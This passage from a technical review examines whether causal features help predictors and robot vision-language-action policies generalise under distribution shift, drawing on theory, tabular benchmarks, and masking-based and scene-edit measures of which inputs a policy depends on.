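Of these three, least squares is best for shifts below about 1.5, anchor regression for shifts from there to about 3.5, and the causal coefficient for larger shifts. In training, *A* shifted *X* by 1 in either direction, so the causal coefficient is best only when the new environment shifts *X* more than three times as far as the training data did.

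The kind of shift matters as well as its size. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable *H* instead of *X*, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every shift they plotted. In driving, *H* might be a hazard that the driver sees but the car's sensors don't detect. A policy that uses only the direct causes among its inputs has no protection if such hazards become more common.

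### Correlated features that stay reliable

Some features that do not cause the target are still safe to use for prediction. Kühne and colleagues define a set of features called the stable blanket. It contains the target's direct causes, the direct effects that the allowed interventions cannot disturb even indirectly, and the other direct causes of those effects. In every environment that these interventions can produce, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has an error no larger than that of the best predictor based on the direct causes alone. In the example above, if nothing could change *s*, *Z* would belong to the stable blanket and (X + Z)/2 would be the better predictor in every environment.

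Even a feature that interventions can disturb may be worth using. In one of their counterexamples, the target is a fair coin toss. A signal copies the result, but under some conditions it shows the wrong side with a probability *p* below one half. Interventions can change how often those conditions occur, so the stable blanket excludes the signal and leaves nothing to predict from. A constant guess of one half has a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the signal never has an error above p(1 − p), which is 0.09 if *p* is 0.1, however often those conditions occur.

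These results assume that nobody intervenes on the target, which in imitation learning is the expert's action. A policy in control replaces that action with its own, so the guarantees do not cover signals like the brake light, even when those signals reliably predict what a human driver is doing.

### Do agents that adapt need a causal model?

The results so far concern a single rule that has to work well in every environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt consider an agent that may use a different rule in each environment, and ask what it must have learned to do well.

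In this setting, the agent observes some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision, and receives a utility, which measures how well things went. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. The shifts are local interventions, which apply a fixed function to a variable's value, for example by setting it to a constant or moving an object by five centimetres. Random mixtures of such interventions also count. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

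Suppose the agent has zero regret under all these shifts. Then someone who knows the utility function and can see the agent's policy under each shift can reconstruct the causal graph of all the variables that influence the utility, along with their probabilities. If the regret is at most a small δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out policies with low regret.

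The proof works by finding the mixtures of shifts at which the agent's best decision changes. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through a small example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, and their numbers also fit a simple sorting task. A part lies in the left or right bin, and a robot arm scores 1 for reaching into the correct bin and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to know whether a machine's setting affects which bin the part lands in.

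The observer first asks what the arm would do if the machine were at setting 0, and the arm reaches left. The observer then describes a mixture in which the machine is at setting 0 with probability *q*, and otherwise someone puts the part in the right bin. As *q* falls from 1, the arm switches to the right bin at *q* = 5/7. Both bins must be equally likely at that point, so if *p* is the probability that setting 0 sends the part left, then (5/7)*p* = 1/2 and *p* = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with setting 1 gives a probability of 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so the observer has learned from the arm's choices alone that the setting affects where the part lands.

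The theorem has several conditions besides the very large set of shifts:

- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes.
- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions where the probabilities happen to cancel exactly.
- No single policy is optimal in every environment. Richens and Everitt call this domain dependence.
- The agent's decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment.

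Data from one environment usually cannot show which of two variables causes the other, because both directions fit the same joint distribution. The theorem therefore implies that an agent trained only on such data cannot reliably have low regret under all shifts unless some further assumption or source of information settles the direction. This is a reason to doubt that more demonstrations from the same kitchen would be enough to make a robot this robust.

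### When actions change the environment

The last condition excludes most of robotics. A robot that pushes a cup changes the cup's position, and the new position affects whether the robot succeeds. Richens and Everitt say that their theorems do not cover such tasks, which include most control and reinforcement learning problems. They expect the results to extend to these tasks, because the condition mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this.

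A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), studies agents whose actions do change the state of the environment. It proves that an agent which can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose a drawer opens with some unknown probability each time the robot pulls it. An observer asks the robot to choose between two goals, opening the drawer at most *k* times in a series of pulls or opening it more than *k* times. A competent robot chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed, so the value of *k* at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the drawer opens.

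If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error of the reconstructed value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here *n* is the largest number of successive subgoals that the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls below the best possible one. For a drawer that opens half the time, with n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.05. Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action need no such model.

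However, this theorem covers new goals in a single, fully observed environment, not new environments. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge. For example, if a latch and a lid always move in the same time step, an agent can plan with the joint probabilities of their movements without knowing which one moves the other. It would need to know this if someone jammed the latch. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of their environment, but still only covers goals in a fixed environment.

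*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) addresses the gap. It proves a version of the 2024 result for agents whose actions affect the environment, with a robot in an industrial plant as one example, and applies it to partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential tasks with incomplete observations. The conditions are demanding, at least in the earlier workshop paper with the numerical example above. There, the agent must act optimally under every mixture of local interventions, and the observer must already know the direct effects of the agent's decision. No robot policy is known to be optimal under such a range of shifts, so the theorem describes an ideal agent more than any existing VLA.

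### A model of the world and the pixels a policy uses

For an agent that met all these conditions, the theorems establish that an observer could work out a causal model from the agent's choices across many shifts or goals. Even then, they would not show which parts of an image affect the agent's actions. Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not how the agent uses it.

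An agent with a perfect causal model may depend strongly on a feature that is not causal. Suppose an agent in the example with *X* and *Z* is told the value of *s* in each new environment. Its best prediction is

(X + sZ)/(1 + s²),

with an expected squared error of 1/(1 + s²). This is below 1 whenever *s* is not zero. At s = −1, where (X + Z)/2 had an error of 3.5, the agent switches to (X − Z)/2 and has an error of 0.5. It generalises better than a predictor that uses *X* alone, and it does so by using *Z*. Richens and Everitt give a similar case, in which an observed variable has no effect on the utility except through the agent's decision, but is informative because it reflects a hidden cause. For a robot, the shadow of a cup behind a box could serve this purpose. A test that blurred the shadow would find that it affects the robot's action, and the robot would be right to use it.

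A policy can also rely on a causal feature and generalise without containing a causal model. The one-line program that sends the gripper to the cup's coordinates works wherever those coordinates are all that matters, yet it has no model of how cups, bowls and people affect one another. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes domain dependence and so excludes tasks where one policy is optimal in every environment. If a policy can observe everything that determines the right action, it can generalise by applying the same rule everywhere. The older invariance results are therefore more relevant to which features a robot policy should use, although they assume that someone has already turned the camera image into a list of separate features.

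## Do predictors built on causal features generalise better on real data?

The strongest evidence against the claim that causal features generalise better comes from studies of prediction, not robot policies. In these studies, a model predicts one column of a table of survey answers or hospital records, such as whether a person has diabetes, from the other columns. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only the likely causes of the predicted column with models that used all the available columns. On all 16 tasks, the models that used all the columns did best, within the margin of error, both on people like those in the training data and on people from a new group.

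### Which columns count as causes

In each task, conditions change between training and testing. In the income task, a model predicts whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000. It trains on people in the United States outside New England and is tested on people from New England. The test group is people without a high-school diploma in the unemployment task and people from the South in the voting task. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, an existing benchmark for such changes.

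Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns by hand, using medical and social research and a doctor's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The wider set of "arguably causal" features also includes those whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain, and those where cause and effect may run both ways. Effects of the target are "anti-causal". Some columns, such as the year of the survey, fit none of these categories.

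Of the 25 features in the diabetes table, four are in the strict causal set: sex, education, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked regularly. The wider set has 17 and includes weight, diet and exercise, which influence the risk of diabetes but also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. For income, the strict set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. It leaves out education, occupation and working hours, which are in the wider set and which most people would use to guess a salary. On seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the strict sets mostly gave the more common answer for everybody.

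### What the comparison found

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 or 23 types of model, depending on the task, and tried 50 settings for each. They chose among the trained models using only data from the training groups. The wider set did at least as well as the strict one on every task, and the full table did at least as well as the wider set, again within the margin of error.

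The size of the advantage varied a lot between tasks. On the income task, the accuracies that Nastl and Hardt plot for New England range from about 60% to about 80%. On the diabetes task, the accuracies for the new group all lie between about 82.5% and 83.5%, including that of a model that gives everyone the same answer. Using the full table could therefore have improved on a constant guess by at most about one percentage point.

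Causal features did not generally give steadier accuracy, which might have made them useful despite their lower accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly less with the full table than with the strict set on seven tasks. The strict set had the smaller fall only on hospital mortality, where its models predicted the same outcome for every patient. These falls are hard to interpret when a model makes the same prediction for everyone. For example, if 65% of people in the training regions earn less than the threshold but only 58% in the new region do, a model that always predicts earnings below the threshold loses seven percentage points of accuracy without using any feature. The falls with the wider set and the full table were indistinguishable on 15 of the 16 tasks.

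Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new group in all five tasks that had them. Predictors that used only anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess on the training groups, and on two tasks they did extremely badly on the new group. Columns with no obvious causal link to the target also helped. Accuracy fell when marital status, employer health insurance or the survey year was removed from the income task in New England, and when opinions on abortion or gun control were removed from the voting task in the South. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such columns reflect social and economic circumstances that the tables do not record directly.

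### Could the sorting be wrong?

Nobody knows the true causes of income, so the result might depend on mistakes in sorting the features. Nastl and Hardt removed each causal feature in turn, and separately added each excluded feature to the wider set. On 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the columns. They repeated the main comparison with balanced accuracy, which weights both answers equally, so a constant guess scores 50%. The additional tests involved about 460,000 models.

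The conclusions held with one exception, the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly in an online learning program. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, raised accuracy in new schools. The skill is clearly a cause of the student's success, so this exception does not support causal features either. The mix of skills differed between the training schools and the new ones, which may explain why including the skill lowered accuracy.

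Automatic methods did not make the causal approach succeed. The invariance method of Peters and colleagues found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could apply it. Two older algorithms classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although it is more plausibly an effect. Nastl and Hardt also used eight tasks to test training methods that look for stable relations without selecting features, such as invariant risk minimisation. None did better than ordinary training on the wider set of features.

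These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced column produced the result, but they cannot make up for causes missing from a table. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary tables meet the assumptions of the worst-case theorem for causal features, though they do not dispute the theorem itself.

### Causal but unstable, stable but not causal

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied to Nastl and Hardt using their own measurements. They looked at income, voting and public health insurance, three tasks with the largest gaps between models using causal features and models using the full table. For each feature, they examined concept shift, which is how much the feature's relation to the target changes between the training groups and the new one. Many supposedly causal features shifted the most, including race and place of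 birth in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the health insurance task. Many features outside the causal sets had almost the same relation to the target in every group. A model with the full table could use these stable features, so its advantage is not surprising.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude from the shifts that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified the features or lacked data on other variables that influence both the features and the target. A third explanation is that these measurements take one feature at a time, whereas the invariance argument concerns all the direct causes of a target together. If immigrants from a certain country tend to be engineers in one region and farm workers in another, birthplace will relate to income differently in the two regions, even if birthplace and occupation together determine income in the same way in both.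 Causal effects can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite studies in which smaller school classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

Non-causal relations can be stable. If a common cause produces both a feature and the target, their correlation lasts as long as the common cause and its links to both stay the same. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of biological markers of disease, where both links may be natural processes that do not vary between data sources.

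Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the importance of stability with artificial data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise.

Here *x* is the causal feature, *r* is a list of features that they call non-causal, and *a* and *b* are fixed. In training, *s* is 1. They fit one linear model to *x* alone and another to all the features, then test each model twice, once with *s* still at 1 and once with *s* at −1, which reverses the relation between *r* and *y*. The model with all the features predicts better when *s* is 1, and the causal model predicts better when *s* is −1. As in the earlier linear example, which model is better depends on how far *s* shifts.

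However, this equation computes *y* from *r*, so *r* is as much a cause of *y* as *x* is. The experiment shows that relying on an unstable feature hurts performance, which would be true whether or not the feature was a cause. It does not show that causal features are the stable ones. A developer who has data from only one environment cannot measure which relations are stable, so causal knowledge is one of the few guides available. Machlanski and colleagues' reply explains the results on the 16 tasks, but does not give an example of real data where the causal features generalise better.

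### When a common cause is missing from the table

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trace the advantage of extra features to hidden confounders, here unrecorded common causes of the features and the target. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps can differ too. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, express this as an average over the hidden variable *Z*:

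P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(z | X) · P(Y | X, z).

Even if the last factor is the same everywhere, the weights P(z | X) change when the hidden variable takes different values in a new environment, and the best-fitting prediction changes with them.

The effect can reverse a trend. Suppose Y = X − 2U, where the hidden variable *U* is 0 in one state and 10 in another, and *X* varies a little around *U*. Within each state, *Y* rises by 1 when *X* rises by 1. From the first state to the second, the average of *X* rises from 0 to 10 while the average of *Y* falls from 0 to −10, so a line fitted to the combined data slopes downwards. Reddy and colleagues produced such a reversal in a simulation, where three training methods designed for generalisation behaved similarly to ordinary regression.

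Knowing the causal effect of *X* is not enough to fix this. In a third state where *U* is 20, a model that predicted *Y* = *X* would be wrong by 40. But a model that also receives the state's average of *X*, written *m*, can learn *Y* = *X* − 2*m*, which works in all three states because the model can infer *U* from *m*. This requires enough observations from the new state to estimate the average. A separate feature that reflects *U* can replace *m*, even if that feature has no effect on *Y*. Reddy and colleagues prove that adding such features increases what a model can learn about the target within each environment and makes the relation between features and target more stable. The extra features also vary more between environments, which can cause other problems.

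To test the explanation on real data, they used eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks with the same sets of features. The table gives average accuracy on the new groups. Group DRO concentrates on the training group with the worst results, and VREx penalises differences in error between training groups.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
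| Standard neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

*Average accuracy on new groups, in per cent, from Reddy and colleagues' 2025 preprint.*

For the boosted trees, moving from the strict set to the wider one adds 6.8 percentage points, while including the remaining columns adds only 0.3. Three of the five methods lose between 0.5 and 1.2 points when they receive the remaining columns. Most of the improvement comes from features that may well be causes, although the target also influences some of them. These averages are therefore stronger evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causes than against using causal features in general. Accuracy also falls less for trees with the wider set (8.1 points) or the full table (8.2) than with the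 strict set (11.3).

The evidence that hidden confounders caused these differences is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the group still gives about the target once the features are known. Their estimates are around 2 for seven of the eight datasets, which cannot be right because a target with two possible values contains at most one bit of information. Even a correct positive estimate would not show that hidden confounders were the cause, since causal effects may differ between groups. Their explanation is sound in simulations where they know the hidden variable, and plausible for the real datasets.

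### From tables to robots

A robot's camera also can't directly record some causes, such as the friction and weight that help determine how firmly to hold an object. The object's material and the shine of a wet surface can be clues to them, much as marital status may be a clue to unrecorded circumstances in the income table. A policy that used only the object's position and shape would not have this information. The link between a wet shine and a slippery surface has a physical basis, so it will probably still hold in a new kitchen.

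The bowl beside the cup is a less reliable cue for where to reach than marriage is for income. Most of the tables compare groups of people within one country, and marriage and income rarely stop being correlated from one region to the next. In a kitchen, anyone can break even a perfect correlation between the bowl and the cup by moving the bowl. The bowl also adds less information. Age, sex, race and birthplace leave most differences in income unexplained, so marriage can still improve the prediction, but a clear view of the cup is nearly enough to determine where to reach.

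Results may also differ between images and tabular data. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) reports consistent gains in new image domains when features are judged by their causal effect on the prediction instead of by invariance alone. These are still classification tasks, in which the model's prediction does not affect the next image.

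Nastl and Hardt also describe a medical case where acting on a prediction would have broken the correlation it relied on. Researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could be treated at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk. A robot policy can fail in the same way because its outputs are actions, as in the brake light example.

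## How can we measure which inputs a policy depends on?

In the studies of tabular data, researchers chose which columns each model received, so they knew which features it could use. A robot policy receives whole camera images, and nobody chooses which parts affect its actions. To find out which parts do, researchers either inspect the numbers inside the network while it processes an unchanged image, or intervene on the input by changing something the policy perceives and checking whether its action changes.

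| Method | What it measures | Does it change the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | How strongly the network draws on each image patch | No |
| Token norms | The size of the network's internal vector for each patch | No |
| Gradients | How fast the output would change with a very small change to each input | No |
| Probes | Whether a simple classifier can recover a fact from the network's internal state | No |
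| Masking | The change in the action after hiding part of the image | Yes, the image |
| Scene edits | The change in the action after altering an object, the lighting or the background | Yes, the scene or a realistic picture of it |

### Reading the network's internal state

Most VLAs contain transformers, which represent each small patch of an image and each piece of the instruction as a vector called a token. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, and the weights in this average are called attention weights. The network already computes these weights, so making a heat map of them takes almost no extra compute.

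An input with a large attention weight can have a small effect on the action, because the effect also depends on the vectors being averaged and on what later layers do with the result. Suppose a patch of wall has a weight of 0.9 and a patch of the cup has a weight of 0.1, but the numbers being averaged are 0.1 for the wall and 5 for the cup. The wall then contributes 0.09 to the average and the cup contributes 0.5.

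Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, combined the weights with these vectors to estimate how much each kind of input contributes to the action. For π0.5, the instruction's share was between 25.6% and 27.9% on LIBERO. But when they replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, the success rate fell by 15% of its original value in one group of LIBERO tasks and by 88% in another. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the instruction's share was only about 1.7%, yet the same replacement cut success by about a third. The share was therefore a poor guide to how much the policy needed the instruction, although an exact match isn't expected, because the share describes single decisions and success depends on a whole run.

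A correlation between attention and failure also doesn't show which caused the other. *DTP* (2026) found that three VLAs gave more attention to irrelevant image regions in failed attempts than in successful ones. Misplaced attention may have caused the failures, but failing may change where a policy attends, because a robot that has missed the object sees a different scene from one that is holding it.

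Token norms are an even less direct measure of what a policy depends on. Using them requires assuming that a patch with a longer vector has more influence on later layers, and their calculation does not involve the action.

Gradients measure how quickly the policy's action changes as each input changes, and one backward pass through the network computes them for every input. However, they describe only the effect of very small changes. If a policy recognises a cup with near certainty, slightly altering a few pixels may have no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though hiding the cup would change the action completely. A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging gradients along a path from a corrupted input to the real one.

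Some methods combine gradients with attention. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) does this for policies that generate an action by gradually removing noise, and adds up the results over all the noise-removal steps. The paper tested the resulting heat maps by masking the regions they highlighted. On Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the maps identified influential regions better than averaged attention weights did, until the effect of masking levelled off. On LIBERO, the maps did better only when more than half of the image patches remained visible.

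A larger comparison found little agreement between such heat maps and interventions. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied eight VLAs that guide a robot through a building. In 7,228 situations, the instruction named a visible landmark, such as a black chair. Sun and colleagues filled in the landmark with the average colour of the rest of the image, and separately filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere. The difference between the two effects measured how much more the output depended on the landmark than on the other area. They compared this difference with a heat map made from attention and gradients, in 23 combinations of model, output type and edited camera frames. The correlations ranged from 0.016 to 0.182, with a median of 0.047. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, because each situation had only one comparison area,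 but the correlations are too low for the heat maps to replace the edits.

Probes instead test whether a network's internal state contains some piece of information. Jiang and colleagues used scenes with six objects and changed which object the instruction named. Their probes recovered the newly named object almost perfectly from the internal states of π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, which is unsurprising because those states are computed from the instruction. But on LIBERO, π0.5 reached for that object in only 13.0% of trials and for the one in the original instruction in 86.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3% and 96.5%. The new object's name was therefore available inside the network, but changing the instruction, which is an intervention, showed that it had little effect on where the gripper went.

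### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Masking became popular for policies through work on Atari games. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2017) blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. The results form a saliency map, a heat map of how important each part of an image is to the output.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had additional experimental support. Many claims went well beyond what the maps showed. One example comes from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Once an agent has cut a tunnel through the bricks, the tunnel often lights up in the map, which suggests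 that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues tested this with a version of the game that let them set every object's position. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should have been salient wherever it was. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they moved the bricks to the left and more salient when they moved them to the right. The pattern also changed when they moved the ball and the paddle along with the bricks. The saliency map seemed to depend on the tunnel's location as much as on the tunnel itself.

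Atrey and colleagues also studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers. These changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The saliency map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, even though a score does not determine the right move. It did not show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would lower its reward the most. They therefore recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

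Their criticism applies even to maps that come from interventions. Blurring a patch changes the pixels but not the state of the game, and produces a picture the game would never show. Moving the bricks changes the state, so the game draws a normal picture. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later compared the masking methods and introduced numerical tests of whether their maps reflect what the agent uses. It also introduced a way to tune the methods' parameters, which affect the results.

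### Editing the scene

In the cup-and-bowl example, we can measure dependence directly by editing the scene. If moving the bowl by 30 cm moves the gripper by 15 cm, the policy gives the bowl's position half the weight. Masking the bowl does not measure this weight, because the result depends on what the policy does when it cannot see a bowl.

To test the invariance condition, *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) compares a policy's actions on pairs of images in which the robot and the task objects are in the same positions but the lighting, distractors or surfaces differ. It calls the difference between the two actions "action drift". Drift does not measure error, since two similar actions can both be wrong.

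Some models respond more strongly than others to any visual change, so the effect of removing one input is easier to interpret when compared with a reference change. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) takes an object that a driving model's written reasoning gives as the reason for its action and removes it from the camera images. It then reports the resulting change in the planned path relative to the change from blanking the cameras.

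Some edits should make a good policy fail. In *VLA-Trace* (2026), replacing the target object with background lowered average success by about 76 points for π0.5 and 60 points for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. A robot that cannot see its target is unlikely to grasp it, so these drops are evidence that both policies depend on a causal feature. For the original OpenVLA, hiding the robot lowered success more than hiding the target did (69 points against 48). Masking the background also reduced success for all the models, which is more worrying, although the background in that test included the scene's general layout.

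Scene edits test only the features that the experimenter thought of changing. Physical edits also take time, and edits to photographs must be made carefully to look realistic. Masking is less precise, but experimenters can use it to search a whole image without guessing in advance which object matters.

### How the Interventional Significance Score works

The Interventional Significance Score is a masking method. It adapts a procedure for image classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). Zhang and colleagues compute it for a camera image as follows:

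1. Run the policy on the original image and record its action, a*.
2. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of random ones and zeros, and enlarge it to the size of the image. This is the mask.
3. Keep the original image where the mask is one, and use a blurred copy where it is zero.
4. Run the policy on the result and compute the squared change in its action, δ = ‖a − a*‖².
5. Repeat with new masks. The score of each region is the average δ over the masks that blurred it.

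In symbols, let *N* be the number of masks, *p* the probability that a mask keeps a region, and m_ik equal 1 if mask *k* keeps region *i* and 0 if it blurs it. The score of region *i* is

S_i = Σ_k (1 − m_ik)·δ_k / (N(1 − p)).

The denominator is the expected number of masks that blur the region, not the actual number. This makes the estimate unbiased, or correct on average over random draws of masks. It also adds some noise, since a region that happens to be blurred more often than expected gets a higher score. For a sequence of images, the computer can score every few frames and interpolate the scores for the rest.

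*Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that RISE's score for a pixel is essentially the classifier's average output when that pixel is visible. ISS instead scores a region by the average change in the action when that region is blurred.

Blurring random sets of regions can reveal dependence that blurring one region at a time would miss. Suppose the policy can locate the cup from either of two regions, so its action changes by 1 when both are blurred but doesn't change when only one is. If each mask blurs each region independently with probability one half, and a region's score is the average change in action over the masks that blur it, then both regions score 0.5, while a region that the policy ignores scores 0.25.

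This average differs from Zhang and colleagues' formal definition of ISS, which replaces a single token with the average token from the training data and leaves the others unchanged. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased concerns the average over random masks, so it does not show that the algorithm estimates the quantity in the definition.

### Why the squared change?

The definition measures an intervention's effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. The algorithm instead uses the squared change in the action. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the policy's actions follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the image and whose variance σ² is fixed and equal in every direction.

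Let μ₁ be the mean action for the original image and μ₂ the mean for the blurred one. The KL divergence is the average, over actions *a* from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities. For these Gaussians it equals

E[‖a − μ₂‖² − ‖a − μ₁‖²] / (2σ²).

If the action has *d* dimensions, the average of ‖a − μ₁‖² is dσ², and the average of ‖a − μ₂‖² is dσ² + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖². The terms dσ² cancel, which leaves

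KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²).

Since σ is fixed, ranking interventions by squared change gives the same order as ranking them by KL divergence.

The argument fails when several actions are equally good. Suppose a robot can pass a vase 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, and the policy chooses each side half the time. The policy's mean action is to go straight into the vase. If blurring a patch made the policy always go straight, the squared change in the mean would be zero, even though every action would have changed and the robot would now hit the vase every time.

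Comparing single actions instead of means creates another problem, because two runs on the same unblurred image could differ by 20 cm, a squared change of 400. This matters for π0.5, which Zhang and colleagues tested, because it generates each action from random noise. An experimenter can use the same noise in both runs, but a slight blur may still make the policy switch from one side of the vase to the other. The blurred patch would get a high score even though both actions were right.

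Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their argument to policies with one dominant way of doing a task. They plot the gripper's paths for four tasks as examples. The restricted argument applies better to reaching for a single cup than to choosing among several.

### From scores to the Nuisance Mass Ratio

ISS gives a score for each region, and the Nuisance Mass Ratio condenses these scores into one number. If *H* is the set of highest-scoring regions in an image, then

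NMR = (number of regions in H that show nuisance parts of the scene) / (number of regions in H),

averaged over images. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues usually take the top 10% of the pixels in the heat map. They report that tasks with a lower NMR tend to have higher success rates.

An example with three patches shows why the ranking matters. Suppose masking patch A moves the action by 1, masking B moves it by 0.2 and masking C has no effect. The effects add, and each mask hides each patch with probability one half. When A is hidden, the total change is 1 or 1.2, depending on B, so the average squared change is (1 + 1.44)/2 = 1.22. When B is hidden, the total change is 0.2 or 1.2, so the average is (0.04 + 1.44)/2 = 0.74. When C is hidden, the total change is 0, 0.2, 1 or 1.2, so the average is 2.48/4 = 0.62.

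| Patch | Effect on its own | Score | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.22 | 47% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.74 | 29% |
| C | 0 | 0.62 | 24% |

The ranking is correct, but C scores well above zero because other patches are often hidden at the same time. If A and B show the cup and C shows the wall, a measure based on the highest-scoring patch shows no dependence on the wall. A measure based on total mass, the share of all the scores that lies on nuisance regions, gives a dependence of 24%. Zhang and colleagues use only the highest-scoring regions for the NMR in their main text, but they define a measure based on total mass in an appendix.

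The problem with total mass gets worse with more inert patches. If a 7 by 7 grid contained A, B and 47 patches like C, the inert patches would account for 94% of the total score. Subtracting the average change over all masks (0.62) from every score would solve this, leaving 0.60 for A, 0.12 for B and 0 for the rest.

Ranking is safer, but it can also fail. The top 10% of a 49-patch grid is about five patches, so if only A and B affect the action, the other three are inert. If those three show the wall, the NMR is 60% for a policy that ignores the wall completely. The ranking can also be wrong when effects oppose each other. If masking B moved the action by 0.2 in the opposite direction to masking A, the scores would be 0.82 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.42 for C. The inert patch C would then rank above B, because masking B partly cancels the effect of masking A.

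NMR also depends on the camera. A heat map with random scores would have an NMR equal to the nuisance share of the image, which is higher for a camera that shows a lot of wall. In a jar-closing task under four kinds of disturbance, Zhang and colleagues found NMRs between 0.02 and 0.15 for the wrist camera and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the front camera. Some of this gap may come from what each camera shows rather than how the policy uses the image.

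### Cost and tests of fidelity

Zhang and colleagues use 100 masks with *p* = 0.3. They describe *p* inconsistently, as either the probability of keeping a region or the share of the image to mask. Their formula fits the first meaning, in which each mask blurs about 70% of the image. Masking each patch separately would take 768 runs of the policy, because there are three cameras and each image has 16 by 16 patches. Scoring one moment with the 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy. The method is therefore practical for analysing recordings but too slow to monitor a moving robot.

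They chose the settings that changed the policy's actions least. This suggests that the masked images were not too disruptive, but it does not show that the heat maps were the most accurate. Using more masks should make the estimate for a given image more precise.

One study tested the heat maps' fidelity, meaning whether they reflect what the policy uses, by changing textures, warping shapes or blurring patches in the nuisance regions of 1,000 episodes. It then measured how much the heat map and the action each changed. If a heat map follows the policy's behaviour, the two should change together.

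| Method | Correlations for the three kinds of alteration |
|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 |
| Attention weights | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Token norms | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 |

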